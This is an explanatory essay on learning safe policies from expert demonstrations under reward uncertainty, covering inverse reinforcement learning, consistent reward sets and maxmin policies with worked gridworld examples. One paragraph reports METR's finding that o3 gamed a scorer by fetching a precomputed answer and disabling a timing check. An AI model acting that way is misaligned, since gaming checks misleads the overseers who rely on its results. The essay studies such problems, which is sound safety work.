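# Learning safe policies from expert demonstrations when the reward is uncertain

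## Why learn safe behaviour from an expert instead of writing down the reward?

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, by trial and error. After each step the agent receives a number, called the reward, and training shifts its behaviour towards whatever gives the highest total. Somebody has to write the function that calculates the reward. If that function omits something people care about, more training won't fix the problem, because training only makes the agent better at getting a high reward from the function as written.

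One response is to have an expert demonstrate the task instead. People who could not list everything that matters in driving can still drive well, and watching them rules out the many reward functions under which their driving would be poor. Many others usually remain. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed in *Learning safe policies with expert guidance* that the agent should keep all of these and choose behaviour that performs acceptably under each.

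### States, features and value

The standard model of an agent acting over time is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state after the agent takes a given action in a given state. "Markov" means that these chances depend only on the current state and action. A reward function assigns a number to each state, and a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces later rewards by multiplying a reward that arrives after t steps by γ^t. The return is the discounted sum of rewards over a run. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) points out that this sum stays finite even if the run never ends, provided γ is below 1 and rewards are bounded. A policy specifies which action to take in each state, or the probability of taking each action, and its value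 is the average return it earns.

Huang and colleagues also assume that the reward is linear in features. A feature is a measurement of the state on a scale from 0 to 1, for instance whether a car has just hit something or whether it is in the middle lane. Write φ(s) for the list of features of state s and w for a list of weights, one per feature. The reward is then R(s) = w · φ(s): multiply each feature by its weight and add up. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show in two steps what this buys:

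$$E\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t)\Big] = E\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, w\cdot\phi(s_t)\Big] = w\cdot E\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \phi(s_t)\Big] = w\cdot\mu$$

The weights are constants, so they can move outside the average. This leaves μ, the list of the policy's feature counts, where each count is the expected discounted total of one feature under the policy. The policy's value is w · μ, where the weights w set how much each feature count contributes. Two policies with the same feature counts therefore have the same value whatever the weights are.

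A cleaning robot starts in cell 1 of a three-cell corridor. Cell 1 is clean, cell 2 is dusty, and cell 3 is equally dusty and contains a vase that the robot will knock over if it enters. In each cell, the robot can move on or end the run by switching itself off. The features are dust and vase, each equal to 1 where present and 0 elsewhere, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. A robot that goes to the end encounters dust at steps 1 and 2, for a discounted count of 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71. It encounters the vase only at step 2, for a discounted count of 0.81.

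| Policy | Dust count | Vase count | Value if w = (0.5, 0) | Value if w = (0.5, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch off at once | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stop after cell 2 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Go to the end | 1.71 | 0.81 | 0.855 | 0.045 |

The robot can also mix policies. If it tosses a fair coin before it sets off and then either stops after cell 2 or goes to the end, its feature counts are the averages of those two rows, 1.305 and 0.405. The same is true for any number of policies and any odds, with the averages weighted by the odds, and Abbeel and Ng use this fact.

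Behind the feature counts lies a finer description of a policy, its occupancy measure: how often, discounted over time, the policy visits each state and takes each action there. For the robot that goes to the end, the visits come to 1 for cell 1, 0.9 for cell 2 and 0.81 for cell 3. If x_sa stands for the entry for state s and action a, then

$$\mu=\sum_s \phi(s)\sum_a x_{sa},\qquad \sum_a x_{sa}=\Pr(s_0=s)+\gamma\sum_{s',a'}x_{s'a'}\,P(s\mid s',a')$$

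The right-hand equation sets the visits to a state equal to the chance of starting there plus the discounted flow of visits into it. Any set of non-negative numbers that satisfies this equation for every state describes the visits made by some policy. Because the equations are linear, we can search for a good policy over a flat-sided region of numbers, which is much easier to work with than the list of all policies.

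### What the designer leaves out

The last two columns of the table show the difficulty. Suppose people would endorse weights of 0.5 for dust and −1 for a broken vase, but the designer forgot about vases, which gives them a weight of zero. The best policy under the designer's reward goes to the end and collects 0.855, but under the endorsed weights it is worth 0.045, a tenth of what stopping would have earned. The robot is correctly optimising the reward it was given. It would break the vase even if cell 3 held a hundredth as much dust, because that reward has no penalty for breaking it.

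*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) calls this kind of harm a negative side effect. It argues that an objective covering one aspect of a large environment implicitly expresses indifference about all the others. Adding a penalty for broken vases protects only the vases. A room also has electrical sockets to short out and walls to scrape, and a designer who has to foresee every such effect will miss some. The paper expects the overlooked effects to be mostly harmful because people have often arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, so a random disturbance is more likely to make things worse than better.

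The robot may also be unable to recognise what the designer left out. In *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues imagine a designer who has dirt, grass and a target in mind but forgets that lava might exist. The robot receives raw sensor readings, with no label for lava. The designer has fitted the reward only to readings from the three familiar terrains, so the reward for lava depends on how the fitted function happens to extrapolate.

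Forgetting a concern is only one way to get a reward wrong. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) sorts nine faulty rewards in four test environments into those that give the right concerns the wrong weights, those that measure a concern by the wrong quantity, and those that take in too small a part of the world. Uncertainty about w can cover wrong weights, including a weight the designer wrongly left at zero, but not a concern that none of the features measures. If a robot has no feature that detects vases, for example, considering more rewards will not make it careful around them.

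Present-day systems also exploit faulty scoring. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), the evaluation organisation METR reports that OpenAI's model o3 exploited the scoring set-up in every run METR generated on one research-engineering task. In one example, when asked for a fast program, o3 fetched the answer the scorer had already computed and disabled the timing check. o3 received no reward for these scores, so METR treats the behaviour as a habit learned in training, where cheating had presumably been rewarded.

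### Copying what the expert does

Abbeel and Ng use highway driving to argue for learning from demonstrations. A driver has to balance speed, following distance, and distance from the kerb and from pedestrians, along with a mild preference for the middle lane and a dislike of changing lanes too often. Although Abbeel and Ng can drive, they did not believe they could confidently assign weights to these factors. They report that, in practice, engineers adjust the reward by hand until the behaviour looks right. A driving instructor instead teaches a teenager by showing them how to drive.

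The most direct way to use demonstrations is behavioural cloning. This means recording the states the expert was in and the action the expert took in each, then training a model to predict the action from the state, in the same way one would train a program to label photographs. Behavioural cloning doesn't use a reward, so it avoids the risk of specifying one wrongly.

Cloning is unreliable in states that the expert never visited. Gammelli and colleagues describe how a small error takes the clone to a slightly unfamiliar state, where its predictions are a little worse, and the errors compound until it is far from anything in the recordings. In their example, a robot learns to cross a city by copying an expert's turns and then comes to a junction that the expert never used. Abbeel and Ng's baselines included a crude version of cloning that repeated the expert's action wherever the data contained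 one and moved at random everywhere else.

One remedy for this drift is DAgger, which Gammelli and colleagues describe. The clone acts for a while, the expert gives the right action for each state the clone reached, and the clone retrains on the enlarged record. This reduces the drift, but it needs an expert who stays on call, and it runs a half-trained policy in the environment to find out where it fails.

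Cloning also discards the reasons for an action. If an expert demonstrates the corridor task by cleaning cell 2 and stopping, a clone that ties its actions to positions learns to advance from cell 1 and to switch off in cell 2. If the vase is then moved to cell 2, the clone still advances from cell 1 and hits it.

### Guessing what the expert wants

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) tries to recover those reasons by looking for a reward function under which the observed behaviour is optimal. A learned reward can be useful in new situations where copied actions are not. For example, the city robot might work out that the expert prefers fast roads with few stop signs, and apply that preference in streets the expert never saw.

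An expert's behaviour does not determine a unique reward. Ng and Russell, who set out the problem in 2000 in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, use the term degeneracy to mean that a large set of rewards makes the same policy optimal. Degeneracy arises even when the observer knows the expert's entire policy, so a longer recording of the same expert in the same environment does not remove it. Mario Martin remarks in his lecture notes on their method that the strictly degenerate case is a reward of zero everywhere, which makes every policy optimal, including the expert's.

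In the corridor, stopping after cell 2 is optimal if the dust weight is not negative and the dust and vase weights add up to zero or less. If the dust weight were negative, switching off at once would be better, and if the sum were positive, cell 3 would be worth entering. Weights of (0.5, −1), (0.5, −0.6) and (0, −1) all meet both conditions, though the last pair describes somebody with no interest in cleaning.

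These rewards all reproduce what the expert did in that corridor, but they can lead to different behaviour in another. For example, a longer corridor might have a fourth cell beyond the vase that is dusty and otherwise empty. Stopping after cell 2 is worth 0.45 under both (0.5, −0.6) and (0.5, −1). Under (0.5, −0.6), going to the end is worth about 0.73, so the robot should continue, even though this breaks the vase, as the designer feared. Under (0.5, −1), going to the end is worth only about 0.41, so the robot should stop.

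IRL methods add a rule for choosing one reward from the many that fit the demonstrations. Ng and Russell choose the reward that most sharply separates the expert's policy from the alternatives, and a later family of methods chooses the one that assumes the least beyond what the demonstrations show. Both rules are sensible, but nothing the expert did favours the chosen reward over the others that fit. An agent that optimises this reward as if it were correct therefore has the same problem as a designer who writes one down, because the reward is precise but may be wrong.

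Apprenticeship learning, the aim of Abbeel and Ng's paper, looks for a policy that does about as well as the expert whatever the reward weights are, so it doesn't need to find the true reward. Huang and colleagues do something closely related, but with a different goal.

### Keeping every reward that fits

Huang and colleagues look for the policy whose value is highest when an adversary picks the reward from the consistent reward set, which contains every reward under which the demonstrated behaviour is optimal or close to it. They say they want neither to mimic experts nor to infer their rewards. In the four-cell corridor, suppose the robot knows that dust is worth 0.5 but knows only that the vase weight lies between −0.5 and −1, as the demonstration implies. Stopping after cell 2 earns 0.45 in every case, while going to the end earns between about 0.41 and 0.81, so the robot stops. If the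 vase weight was −0.5, the robot missed out on about 0.36, nearly as much as it earned.

Amodei and colleagues sketched a related idea two years earlier. Their agent holds a probability distribution over rewards, weighted to reflect the belief that random changes to the world tend to do harm, so it has some incentive to avoid changing things. Huang and colleagues don't use probabilities and instead use the expert's behaviour to narrow the set of possible rewards. Their approach also lets the expert and the agent work in different environments, as long as the same features describe both. The three-cell demonstration is informative about the four-cell corridor only because dust and vases mean the same in each.

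In a footnote, Huang and colleagues define a safe policy narrowly, as one that is robust to misspecified rewards and the side effects that follow from them. Of the sources of accidents that Amodei and colleagues list, this definition covers wrong objectives but not others, such as unsafe exploration, where an agent tries harmful actions during training. For example, a robot experimenting with mopping strategies might put a wet mop in an electrical outlet. Huang and colleagues' method uses a reinforcement learning algorithm to find the best policy for a given reward, but it does not guarantee that the algorithm acts safely during training.

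The method also does not protect an agent that is wrong about how its actions affect the world. A separate literature on robust MDPs covers planning for the worst transition probabilities instead of the worst reward, but Huang and colleagues consider the resulting policies very pessimistic. Because value is an average over runs, even a policy with a good value under every remaining reward may break a vase in some runs.

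## Which reward functions remain possible after watching an expert?

Huang and colleagues define their consistent reward set by a test that each list of weights w has to pass. They call the set the consistent reward polytope, P_R:

$$P_R=\{\,w\in[-1,1]^k:\ \mu_E\cdot w\ \ge\ \mu\cdot w-\varepsilon\ \text{ for every }\mu\in P_F\,\}$$

Here k is the number of features and μ_E is the expert's feature counts, so μ_E · w is the expert's return under w. P_F is the set of all feature counts that policies can achieve in the expert's environment, and μ is any member of it. The tolerance ε is the most we allow the expert's return to fall short of the best achievable return. So w remains possible if no policy beats the expert by more than ε under w.

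Testing a particular w only requires finding the best policy for it, because if that policy doesn't beat the expert by more than ε, no other policy does. When w fails, the best policy's feature counts give an inequality that w violates and every consistent reward satisfies.

The designer has to choose ε, because the expert's behaviour doesn't reveal how far it falls short of the best. If ε is too small, the set can exclude the true weights, and a policy that does well under every remaining reward may still do badly under the true one. If ε is too large, the demonstration rules out very little.

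### Grass and gravel

Suppose an expert can reach a goal by two routes. One crosses four cells of grass, and the other crosses one cell of grass and two of gravel. The expert takes the grass. To keep the sums short, ignore discounting, and leave out the goal, since both routes reach it. Write g for the weight of grass and v for the weight of gravel. The expert earns 4g and would have earned g + 2v on the other route, so a consistent reward must satisfy

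$$4g\ \ge\ g+2v-\varepsilon,\qquad\text{or}\qquad 3g-2v\ \ge\ -\varepsilon$$

| Weight of grass | Tolerance | Weight of gravel |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0 | −0.75 or lower |
| −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 or lower |
| −0.1 | 0 | −0.15 or lower |
| −0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 or lower |

In the first row, the expert's three extra cells of grass carry a total penalty of 1.5, so two cells of gravel must carry a total penalty of at least 1.5. A tolerance of 0.5 allows for an expert whose route earned up to 0.5 less reward than the best one. In the last row, the penalty for the extra grass is only 0.3, which is less than the tolerance, so gravel could even have a small positive reward.

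With no tolerance, this one demonstration rules out half of all pairs of weights between −1 and 1. With a tolerance of 0.5 it rules out about 42%, and with a tolerance of 5 it rules out none. Huang and colleagues use 0.5 in their gridworld experiments, where they draw the weights of the demonstrated terrains from the range −0.5 to 0. This tolerance therefore lets their expert lose about as much reward as it would by crossing one cell of the worst such terrain.

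Now suppose the agent also has a feature for water, but the expert's environment had no water. Every policy available to the expert has a water count of zero, so the weight of water does not appear in the constraint and can be anything from −1 to 1. If there had been a third route across two cells of water, the expert would have shown by declining it that the weight of water is −0.75 or less, given g = −0.5 and a tolerance of 0.5. The expert takes the same path in both cases but has different alternatives, which is why the definition compares μ_E with everything in P_F.

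### Where the constraints come from

Huang and colleagues' method can work without an expert if the agent knows some inequalities of the form c · w ≥ b, for example because it has observed that a certain policy earns more than a certain amount. If the agent knows that the grass route is worth at least −2, then 4g ≥ −2, so grass cannot be worse than −0.5. When the observation comes from a sample of runs, the inequality holds only with high probability, but enough runs make the chance of error negligible.

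Usually few such facts are available, and the constraints come from an expert's policy, as in the field. Several experts can also contribute, each with their own environment and tolerance, provided the same weights apply everywhere. A reward must then satisfy every expert's constraints. Suppose a second expert, somewhere without grass, crosses one cell of gravel instead of one cell of water. With no tolerance, this shows that water is worth no more than gravel. The first expert showed that gravel is worth −0.75 or less if grass is worth −0.5, so the same now holds for water, even though neither expert had to choose between grass and water. With a tolerance of 0.5 for each expert, the two tolerances add up, and we can conclude only that water is worth 0 or less.

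Experts may also disagree. If a second person crosses the first field by the gravel route, the two demonstrations together imply that 3g − 2v lies between −ε and ε, so the choice of route hardly matters under any reward that remains. Huang and colleagues count this ability to combine conflicting experts as an advantage, but it can also hide the conflict. The set of possible rewards is never empty, because if all the weights are zero, every policy earns zero and every expert passes the test. An agent that combined two people with incompatible goals would therefore conclude that its choices matter little, without detecting that the goals conflict.

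### The shape of the set

Each policy the expert could have followed gives one linear inequality in w, satisfied by the weights on one side of a flat boundary. P_R is the set of weight vectors with entries between −1 and 1 that satisfy all these inequalities. It is therefore convex, so any weighted average of two consistent rewards is also consistent.

There are infinitely many policies, but only the deterministic ones, which take one fixed action in each state, are needed to define P_R. Mixed policies add no new constraints because an inequality that holds for two policies also holds for any mixture of them. Since there are finitely many deterministic policies, P_R has flat sides and corners. The number of deterministic policies can still be very large. A 10 × 10 grid with four possible moves per cell has 4^100 of them, or about 10^60.

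How much we learn from a demonstration depends on where μ_E lies within P_F. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) describes the zero-tolerance case using the normal cone from geometry, which is the set of all directions in which no point of P_F lies further out than μ_E. In the cleaning robot's corridor, P_F is a triangle whose corners are the three policies of switching off at once, stopping after cell 2, and going to the end. An expert who always stops after cell 2 is at a corner, where many directions qualify. An expert who tosses a coin between stopping after cell 2 and going to the end is in the middle of a side. This leaves only the directions in which the dust and vase weights cancel exactly, because an optimal expert would toss a coin only if the two policies were equally good. If the expert chose among all three policies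 at random, only the all-zero reward would remain.

### From Ng and Russell to the feasible set

The idea of keeping every reward that fits is as old as inverse reinforcement learning. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell began by characterising all the rewards that make a given policy optimal, and only then looked for ways to pick one. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* gives their condition for a finite set of states. Label the actions so that the expert's action in every state is a₁, and let R be the list of rewards, one per state. The expert is optimal if and only if, for every other action a,

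$$(P_{a_1}-P_a)(I-\gamma P_{a_1})^{-1}R\ \ge\ 0$$

where P_a is the table of transition probabilities under action a, I is the identity matrix, and the inequality holds entry by entry. The product of the inverse matrix and R is the list of returns from each state if one follows the expert from there. The first bracket compares where the expert's action leads with where a leads. So the condition is that departing from the expert for a single step, and then going back to the expert's policy, never helps. If no single departure helps, no combination of them does either. On the 10 × 10 grid this takes 300 inequalities, three per cell, in place of 10^60.

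The condition is slightly stricter than Huang and colleagues' condition with zero tolerance. It requires the expert's action to be optimal in every state, while theirs compares returns only from the starting point and so doesn't depend on what the expert would do in states the expert never reaches.

For two decades most research concentrated on choosing a single reward. Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues (2021), in *Provably Efficient Learning of Transferable Rewards*, returned to the whole set, which they call the feasible reward set. *Reward Compatibility* (2025) credits them with the first analysis of how much data it takes to estimate. They let the reward depend on the action as well as the state, and show that the feasible rewards are exactly those of the form

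$$r(s,a)=V(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s')-\zeta(s,a)$$

V can assign any number to each state, and ζ is a penalty that is zero for the actions the expert takes and zero or more for the others. Any such V and ζ give a feasible reward. The V terms are a form of reward shaping, which moves reward between states without changing which policy is best. The penalties make the expert's actions optimal, but they can be any size. As Metelli and colleagues put it, we can learn from watching an expert that an action is optimal but not how much worse the others are.

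That is why rewards that agreed in the three-cell corridor could disagree in the four-cell one. To prove their results on reusing a reward in a new environment, Metelli and colleagues have to make the strong assumption that every reward that fits the expert in the first environment also fits what the expert would do in the second. They mention two ways to avoid this assumption: watch the expert in several environments, or assume that the expert makes mistakes in a way that depends on how much reward those mistakes lose.

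The set of possible rewards is also hard to estimate. *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli, 2023) studies tasks with a fixed number of steps and rewards between −1 and 1. It proves that the number of samples needed grows at least with the cube of the number of steps and with the inverse square of the permitted error, even if the observer can query the environment and the expert in any state. However, a small error in the estimated transition probabilities causes only a small error in the set.

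That reassurance fails for rewards that depend only on the state, the kind Huang and colleagues use. Suppose the expert's action leads to state A with probability 0.51 and otherwise to state B, while the alternative leads to each with probability 0.5. The expert's choice implies that A is worth at least as much as B. If an observer estimates the 0.51 as 0.49, the same choice implies the reverse. A reward of 1 for A and −1 for B belongs to the true set, but the closest reward in the estimated set is 0 for both states. If rewards could depend on actions, a tiny bonus for the expert's action would explain the choice, and the set would barely change. A tolerance of 0.02 also prevents the large change here, but only because the demonstration then rules out no rewards under either estimate.

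### The set as a linear program

Linear programming deals with problems in which everything to be satisfied or maximised is linear in the unknowns, and computers solve large ones routinely. We can describe P_R in this form by adding one unknown per state, U(s), to serve as a ceiling on the return from that state. A list of weights w in the box is consistent if and only if some U satisfies

$$U(s)\ \ge\ w\cdot\phi(s)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,U(s')\quad\text{for every }s\text{ and }a$$

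$$\sum_s\Pr(s_0=s)\,U(s)\ \le\ \mu_E\cdot w+\varepsilon$$

The first line's inequalities, called Bellman inequalities, require the ceiling at each state to be at least the reward there plus the discounted ceiling at the next state, whichever action the agent takes. Applying this repeatedly shows that no policy can earn more than U(s) from s. The second line requires the ceiling at the start to exceed the expert's return by no more than ε, so if both lines hold, no policy beats the expert by more than ε. Conversely, if no policy beats the expert by more than ε, the best achievable return from each state is a valid choice of U. In the field of grass and gravel, U at the start must be at least 4g and at least g + 2v, and at most 4g + ε. Such a U exists only if 3g − 2v ≥ −ε, the same constraint as before.

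On the 10 × 10 grid, the linear program needs 401 inequalities. Huang and colleagues describe writing out P_R as extremely computationally demanding, which is true if one lists a constraint for every policy. The linear program uses extra unknowns to avoid that list, but it requires listing all the states and knowing the transition probabilities. Testing one w at a time requires only an algorithm that finds good policies, so it also suits tasks with continuous states.

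*A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning from Human Demonstrations* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) applies this form to recorded runs, using them to estimate both the expert's visits and the transition probabilities. It allows a positive ε because the expert may be only nearly optimal, and because errors in the estimates may keep the true reward from satisfying the conditions exactly even if the expert is perfect. The linear form also makes it easy to add other information, such as a person's preference for one recorded run over another, which becomes one more linear inequality. The 2026 paper by Kim and colleagues handles several imperfect demonstrators in one environment by repeating the last inequality for each.

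### What kind of expert?

So far we have assumed that the expert is optimal or within ε of optimal, and the set of possible reward functions depends heavily on that assumption. Suppose the expert in the field takes the grass nine times out of ten and the gravel once. If we assume the expert is exactly optimal, we must conclude that the two routes are equally good, since an optimal expert would never take a worse one, and we ignore the fact that the expert mostly chose grass.

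Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, compare the optimal expert with two noisy ones. A Boltzmann expert takes each action with a probability proportional to exp(Q/β), where Q is the return from taking that action and behaving optimally afterwards, and a larger β means a noisier expert. An entropy-regularised expert maximises the return plus a bonus for behaving unpredictably. Its choices follow a similar formula, but its Q includes the bonuses it expects to collect later, so it has some preference for states that keep many options open. In the field there is only one choice to make, and if the two models have the same noise level they agree:

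$$\frac{\Pr(\text{grass})}{\Pr(\text{gravel})}=\exp\!\Big(\frac{3g-2v}{\beta}\Big)$$

| Assumed expert | Weight of gravel if grass is −0.5 |
|---|---|
| Optimal | exactly −0.75 |
| Within 0.5 of optimal | −0.47 or lower |
| Boltzmann, β = 0.1 | about −0.86 |
| Boltzmann, β = 0.2 | about −0.97 |

The Boltzmann model uses how often the expert chose each route, so it gives an equation, whereas the tolerance gives only an inequality. But the answer depends on β, which we cannot infer from the demonstrations because doubling β and all the weights together leaves the expert's behaviour unchanged. If β is unknown, we learn only that gravel is worth less than −0.75. The noisy models also cannot exactly fit an expert who always takes the grass, since no finite weights make the probability of gravel zero.

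Kim and colleagues (2024) argue that methods built on a specific model of decision-making lose their guarantees when people don't behave like the model. A tolerance assumes much less, because it limits the total reward the expert loses through mistakes without specifying which mistakes the expert makes or how often. However, it also leaves a larger set of possible reward functions. None of the three models that Lazzati and Metelli consider reduces the set to a single reward, even when the observer knows the expert's policy exactly.

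### Rewards that fit anything

A constant reward is consistent with nearly as many demonstrations as the all-zero reward. If a run never ends, a reward of c at every step gives every policy the same return, c/(1 − γ), so every policy is optimal. In tasks that end, the return can depend on the length of the run, so a demonstration can rule out some values of c. The expert's route through the field is one cell longer than the alternative, so if all terrain has the same weight c, then c must be at least −ε.

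The size of the weights causes another problem. With zero tolerance, multiplying a consistent reward by any positive number gives another consistent reward, so the set would extend to infinity without the box. With a positive tolerance, shrinking the weights can also make an inconsistent reward consistent. In the field at ε = 0.5, weights of −0.5 for grass and 0.5 for gravel fail the test, as they should, since the expert avoided gravel. Dividing both weights by five makes them pass, even though the two versions rank every pair of policies in the same order. Huang and colleagues prove a general version of this: a reward that is consistent at a tolerance of ε + η becomes consistent at ε when multiplied by ε/(ε + η). So every reward that a positive tolerance excludes will pass if it is scaled down enough. They also mention a relative tolerance, under which the expert must achieve a fraction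 1 − ε of the best return. This test is unaffected by scale but makes sense only when returns are positive.

Kim and colleagues (2026) fix the scale by requiring rewards to be non-negative and to add up to 1 over all pairs of states and actions. This excludes the all-zero reward but still allows a constant reward. The constraint also changes how strict a given tolerance is. In their 20 × 20 grid with five actions, the average reward is 1/2000, so a tolerance chosen for weights between −1 and 1 needs to be converted to this scale.

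Lazzati and Metelli point out that a worst-case method must restrict the set of rewards to something bounded, because otherwise the worst case is infinitely bad for every policy. Their own method plans with an average member of a bounded subset. They also note that it is unclear what bias a particular box introduces. In the field example with zero tolerance, the box rules out a weight of −1 for grass, because gravel would then have to be −1.5 or lower, even though the expert's behavior is consistent with grass being that bad.

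An agent that keeps the whole set of possible rewards doesn't need to remove degenerate ones, but every policy earns zero under the all-zero reward, so no policy can have a worst-case return above zero. The agent can rule out the all-zero reward if it knows one nonzero weight in advance, such as the target's value of 10 in Huang and colleagues' gridworld.

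## What does acting safely mean when several rewards remain possible?

In symbols, Huang and colleagues look for the policy with the highest expected return under its worst consistent reward:

$$\max_{\mu\in P_F}\ \min_{w\in P_R}\ w\cdot\mu$$

P_R is still the set of weights that fit the expert's demonstration, but P_F is now the set of feature counts the agent can achieve in its own environment, which may differ from the expert's. A policy whose feature counts solve this problem is called a maxmin policy. It is judged by its return, whereas *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012) judges a policy by its shortfall from the best policy for each reward, which can favour different behaviour.

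### A game against an adversary

We can read the formula as a game. The agent picks a policy, then an adversary looks at it and picks the consistent reward that gives that policy the lowest return. The game is zero-sum, meaning that whatever one player gains, the other loses. The adversary is hypothetical, but because the true weights are unknown, planning against it prepares the agent for every consistent reward. Syed and Schapire had earlier used game theory to find policies nearly as good as an expert's, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*.

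Suppose an agent knows that grass is worth −0.1 per cell. It watches an expert cross one cell of mud and one of sand when the only alternative was ten cells of grass. If m and s are the weights of mud and sand and the tolerance is zero, the expert's choice implies that m + s ≥ −1. Either terrain could be worth as little as −1 per cell, but not both. The agent must next cross either four cells of mud or four of sand.

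| Policy | m = −1, s = 0 | m = 0, s = −1 | m = s = −0.5 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mud | −4 | 0 | −2 | −4 |
| Sand | 0 | −4 | −2 | −4 |
| Toss a fair coin | −2 | −2 | −2 | −2 |

The coin toss gives an average of two cells of each terrain, so its expected return is 2(m + s), which is never below −2. No policy can guarantee more, because every policy earns −2 when both weights are −0.5.

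This is an instance of the minimax theorem, which in this setting states that

$$\max_{\mu\in P_F}\min_{w\in P_R} w\cdot\mu\;=\;\min_{w\in P_R}\max_{\mu\in P_F} w\cdot\mu$$

On the left the agent commits first, and on the right the adversary does. Although moving second usually helps, the order makes no difference here. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, proves this for any convex, closed and bounded set of rewards. The proof also requires w · μ to be linear in each of w and μ, and the agent's options to form a convex set, which they do because the agent can mix policies.

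The order of moves can matter when the set of possible rewards is not convex. If the set contained only the first two columns of the table, an agent that moved after the adversary would know which terrain was harmless and lose nothing, while an agent that moved first could still guarantee only −2.

By the theorem, there is always a consistent reward under which no policy earns more than the maxmin value. Training an agent on that reward in the ordinary way doesn't guarantee a safe policy. In the example, the reward makes mud and sand equally good, so the agent could learn to always cross the mud, with a worst case of −4. Huang and colleagues' algorithms avoid this by returning a random mixture of policies.

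### What a mixture guarantees

The guarantee of −2 is an average over coin tosses. If mud is worth −1 and sand is worth 0, half the runs earn −4 and half earn 0. The adversary in the formula knows the odds but must choose the weights before the coin lands. That order is right when the weights don't depend on the toss, but it means the guarantee does not cover any single run. If losing 4 even once is unacceptable, tossing the coin is no safer than always choosing the mud.

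In some environments, a policy can achieve the same average while depending less on chance. If the agent could cross two cells of mud and then two of sand, every run would earn at least −2. The feature counts would match those of the coin toss, so the maxmin objective would give both policies the same score. A designer who prefers the steadier policy would have to add that preference separately.

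Grand-Clément also shows that the agent can always achieve the best worst case without remembering its past, by using a stationary policy, which picks actions in each state with fixed odds. If the agent could choose between mud and sand at each of the four steps, tossing a coin each time would give the same average as tossing once at the start. But only one run in sixteen would cross nothing but mud with a toss at each step, compared with one in two with a single toss.

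The average is also over starting points. Suppose the agent is equally likely to start at X, where it must cross four cells of mud, or at Y, where it can cross either four cells of sand or twelve of grass. Crossing the grass loses 1.2 and crossing the sand could lose 4, so an agent that always started at Y would take the grass. But averaged over both starts, the worst case is −2 if the agent takes the sand at Y and −2.6 if it takes the grass. If mud is terrible then sand is harmless, so a good result at one start offsets a loss at the other. The maxmin policy therefore sends the agent across the sand at Y, even though the agent can see that it did not start at X. Grand-Clément gives an example with the same structure and concludes that when rewards are uncertain, there may be no policy that is best for every starting point. An ordinary MDP always has one. A designer who wants protection from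 each starting point has to solve a separate problem for each.

So far the agent has not seen any rewards while acting. Grand-Clément considers what would change if it did, using an example where one of two actions gives a reward of 1 at every step, the other gives 0, and the agent doesn't know which is which. With a discount factor of 0.9, choosing at random each time guarantees an expected return of 5. An agent that sees its first reward learns which action is better and can guarantee an expected return of 9.5. This improvement depends on there being only two possible reward functions. A convex set would also contain every weighted average of the two, so both actions might give 0.5, and the return would then be 5 whatever the agent did. Seeing rewards could still help if the true reward is better than the worst case, but it would not improve the guarantee.

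### Terrain the expert never met

Like water in the field of grass and gravel, any feature missing from the expert's environment can have a weight anywhere from −1 to 1. Feature counts are never negative, so the worst weight for any policy that meets the feature is −1. The worst-case return then splits into two parts:

$$\min_{w\in P_R} w\cdot\mu\;=\;\min_{w\in P_R}\Big(\sum_{j\ \text{familiar}} w_j\mu_j\Big)\;-\;\sum_{j\ \text{new}}\mu_j$$

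In effect, the agent receives a penalty of 1 for each cell of unfamiliar terrain, with later cells discounted. A maxmin agent treats this terrain the same way whether the upper limit on its weight is 1 or zero, so the possibility that new terrain is very rewarding doesn't affect its choices.

A penalty discourages the agent from entering new terrain, but the agent will still enter it if the alternative is worse. For example, an agent might be able to reach its goal either directly, across six cells of grass and two of water, or by a detour across twelve cells of grass. It knows the weight of grass, g, and has never seen an expert near water. If we ignore discounting and the reward for reaching the goal, the worst-case total reward is 6g − 2 for the direct route and 12g for the detour.

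| Weight of grass | Lowest allowed weight of water | Direct route, worst case | Detour | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | −1 | −2.6 | −1.2 | Detour |
| −0.1 | −0.2 | −1.0 | −1.2 | Cross the water |
| −0.5 | −1 | −5 | −6 | Cross the water |
| −0.5 | −2 | −7 | −6 | Detour |

With a lower limit of −1 for water, the choice switches at g = −1/3, where both routes have a worst case of −4. Mixing the routes doesn't help, because the same weight for water is worst for every mixture. The second and fourth rows change only the lower limit, and the agent's choice changes with it. The demonstration contains no information about that limit, so whether the agent enters the water depends on a number the designer picked for convenience.

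Uncertainty about familiar terrain can also lead the agent to cross the water. Suppose the agent knows about grass only from the earlier expert, who crossed four cells of it when he could have crossed one cell of grass and two of gravel. With zero tolerance, that demonstration allows grass to be worth as little as −2/3 if gravel is worth −1. The worst cases are now −6 for the direct route and −8 for the detour, so the agent crosses the water, even if grass is really worth −0.1, because the maxmin policy depends only on the set of possible weights.

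In Huang and colleagues' gridworld tests without random movement, the maxmin policy completely avoided a terrain that was missing from the demonstration. Given the arithmetic above, that result must depend partly on the maps and weights they used. The method does not ensure that an agent avoids unfamiliar terrain.

### Why the agent may prefer to do nothing

The all-zero reward causes another weakness, which Huang and colleagues do not mention. It keeps every worst-case return at zero or below unless the agent knows some weight in advance, so any policy that is sure to earn zero is a maxmin policy. In many environments, the agent can earn zero by doing nothing.

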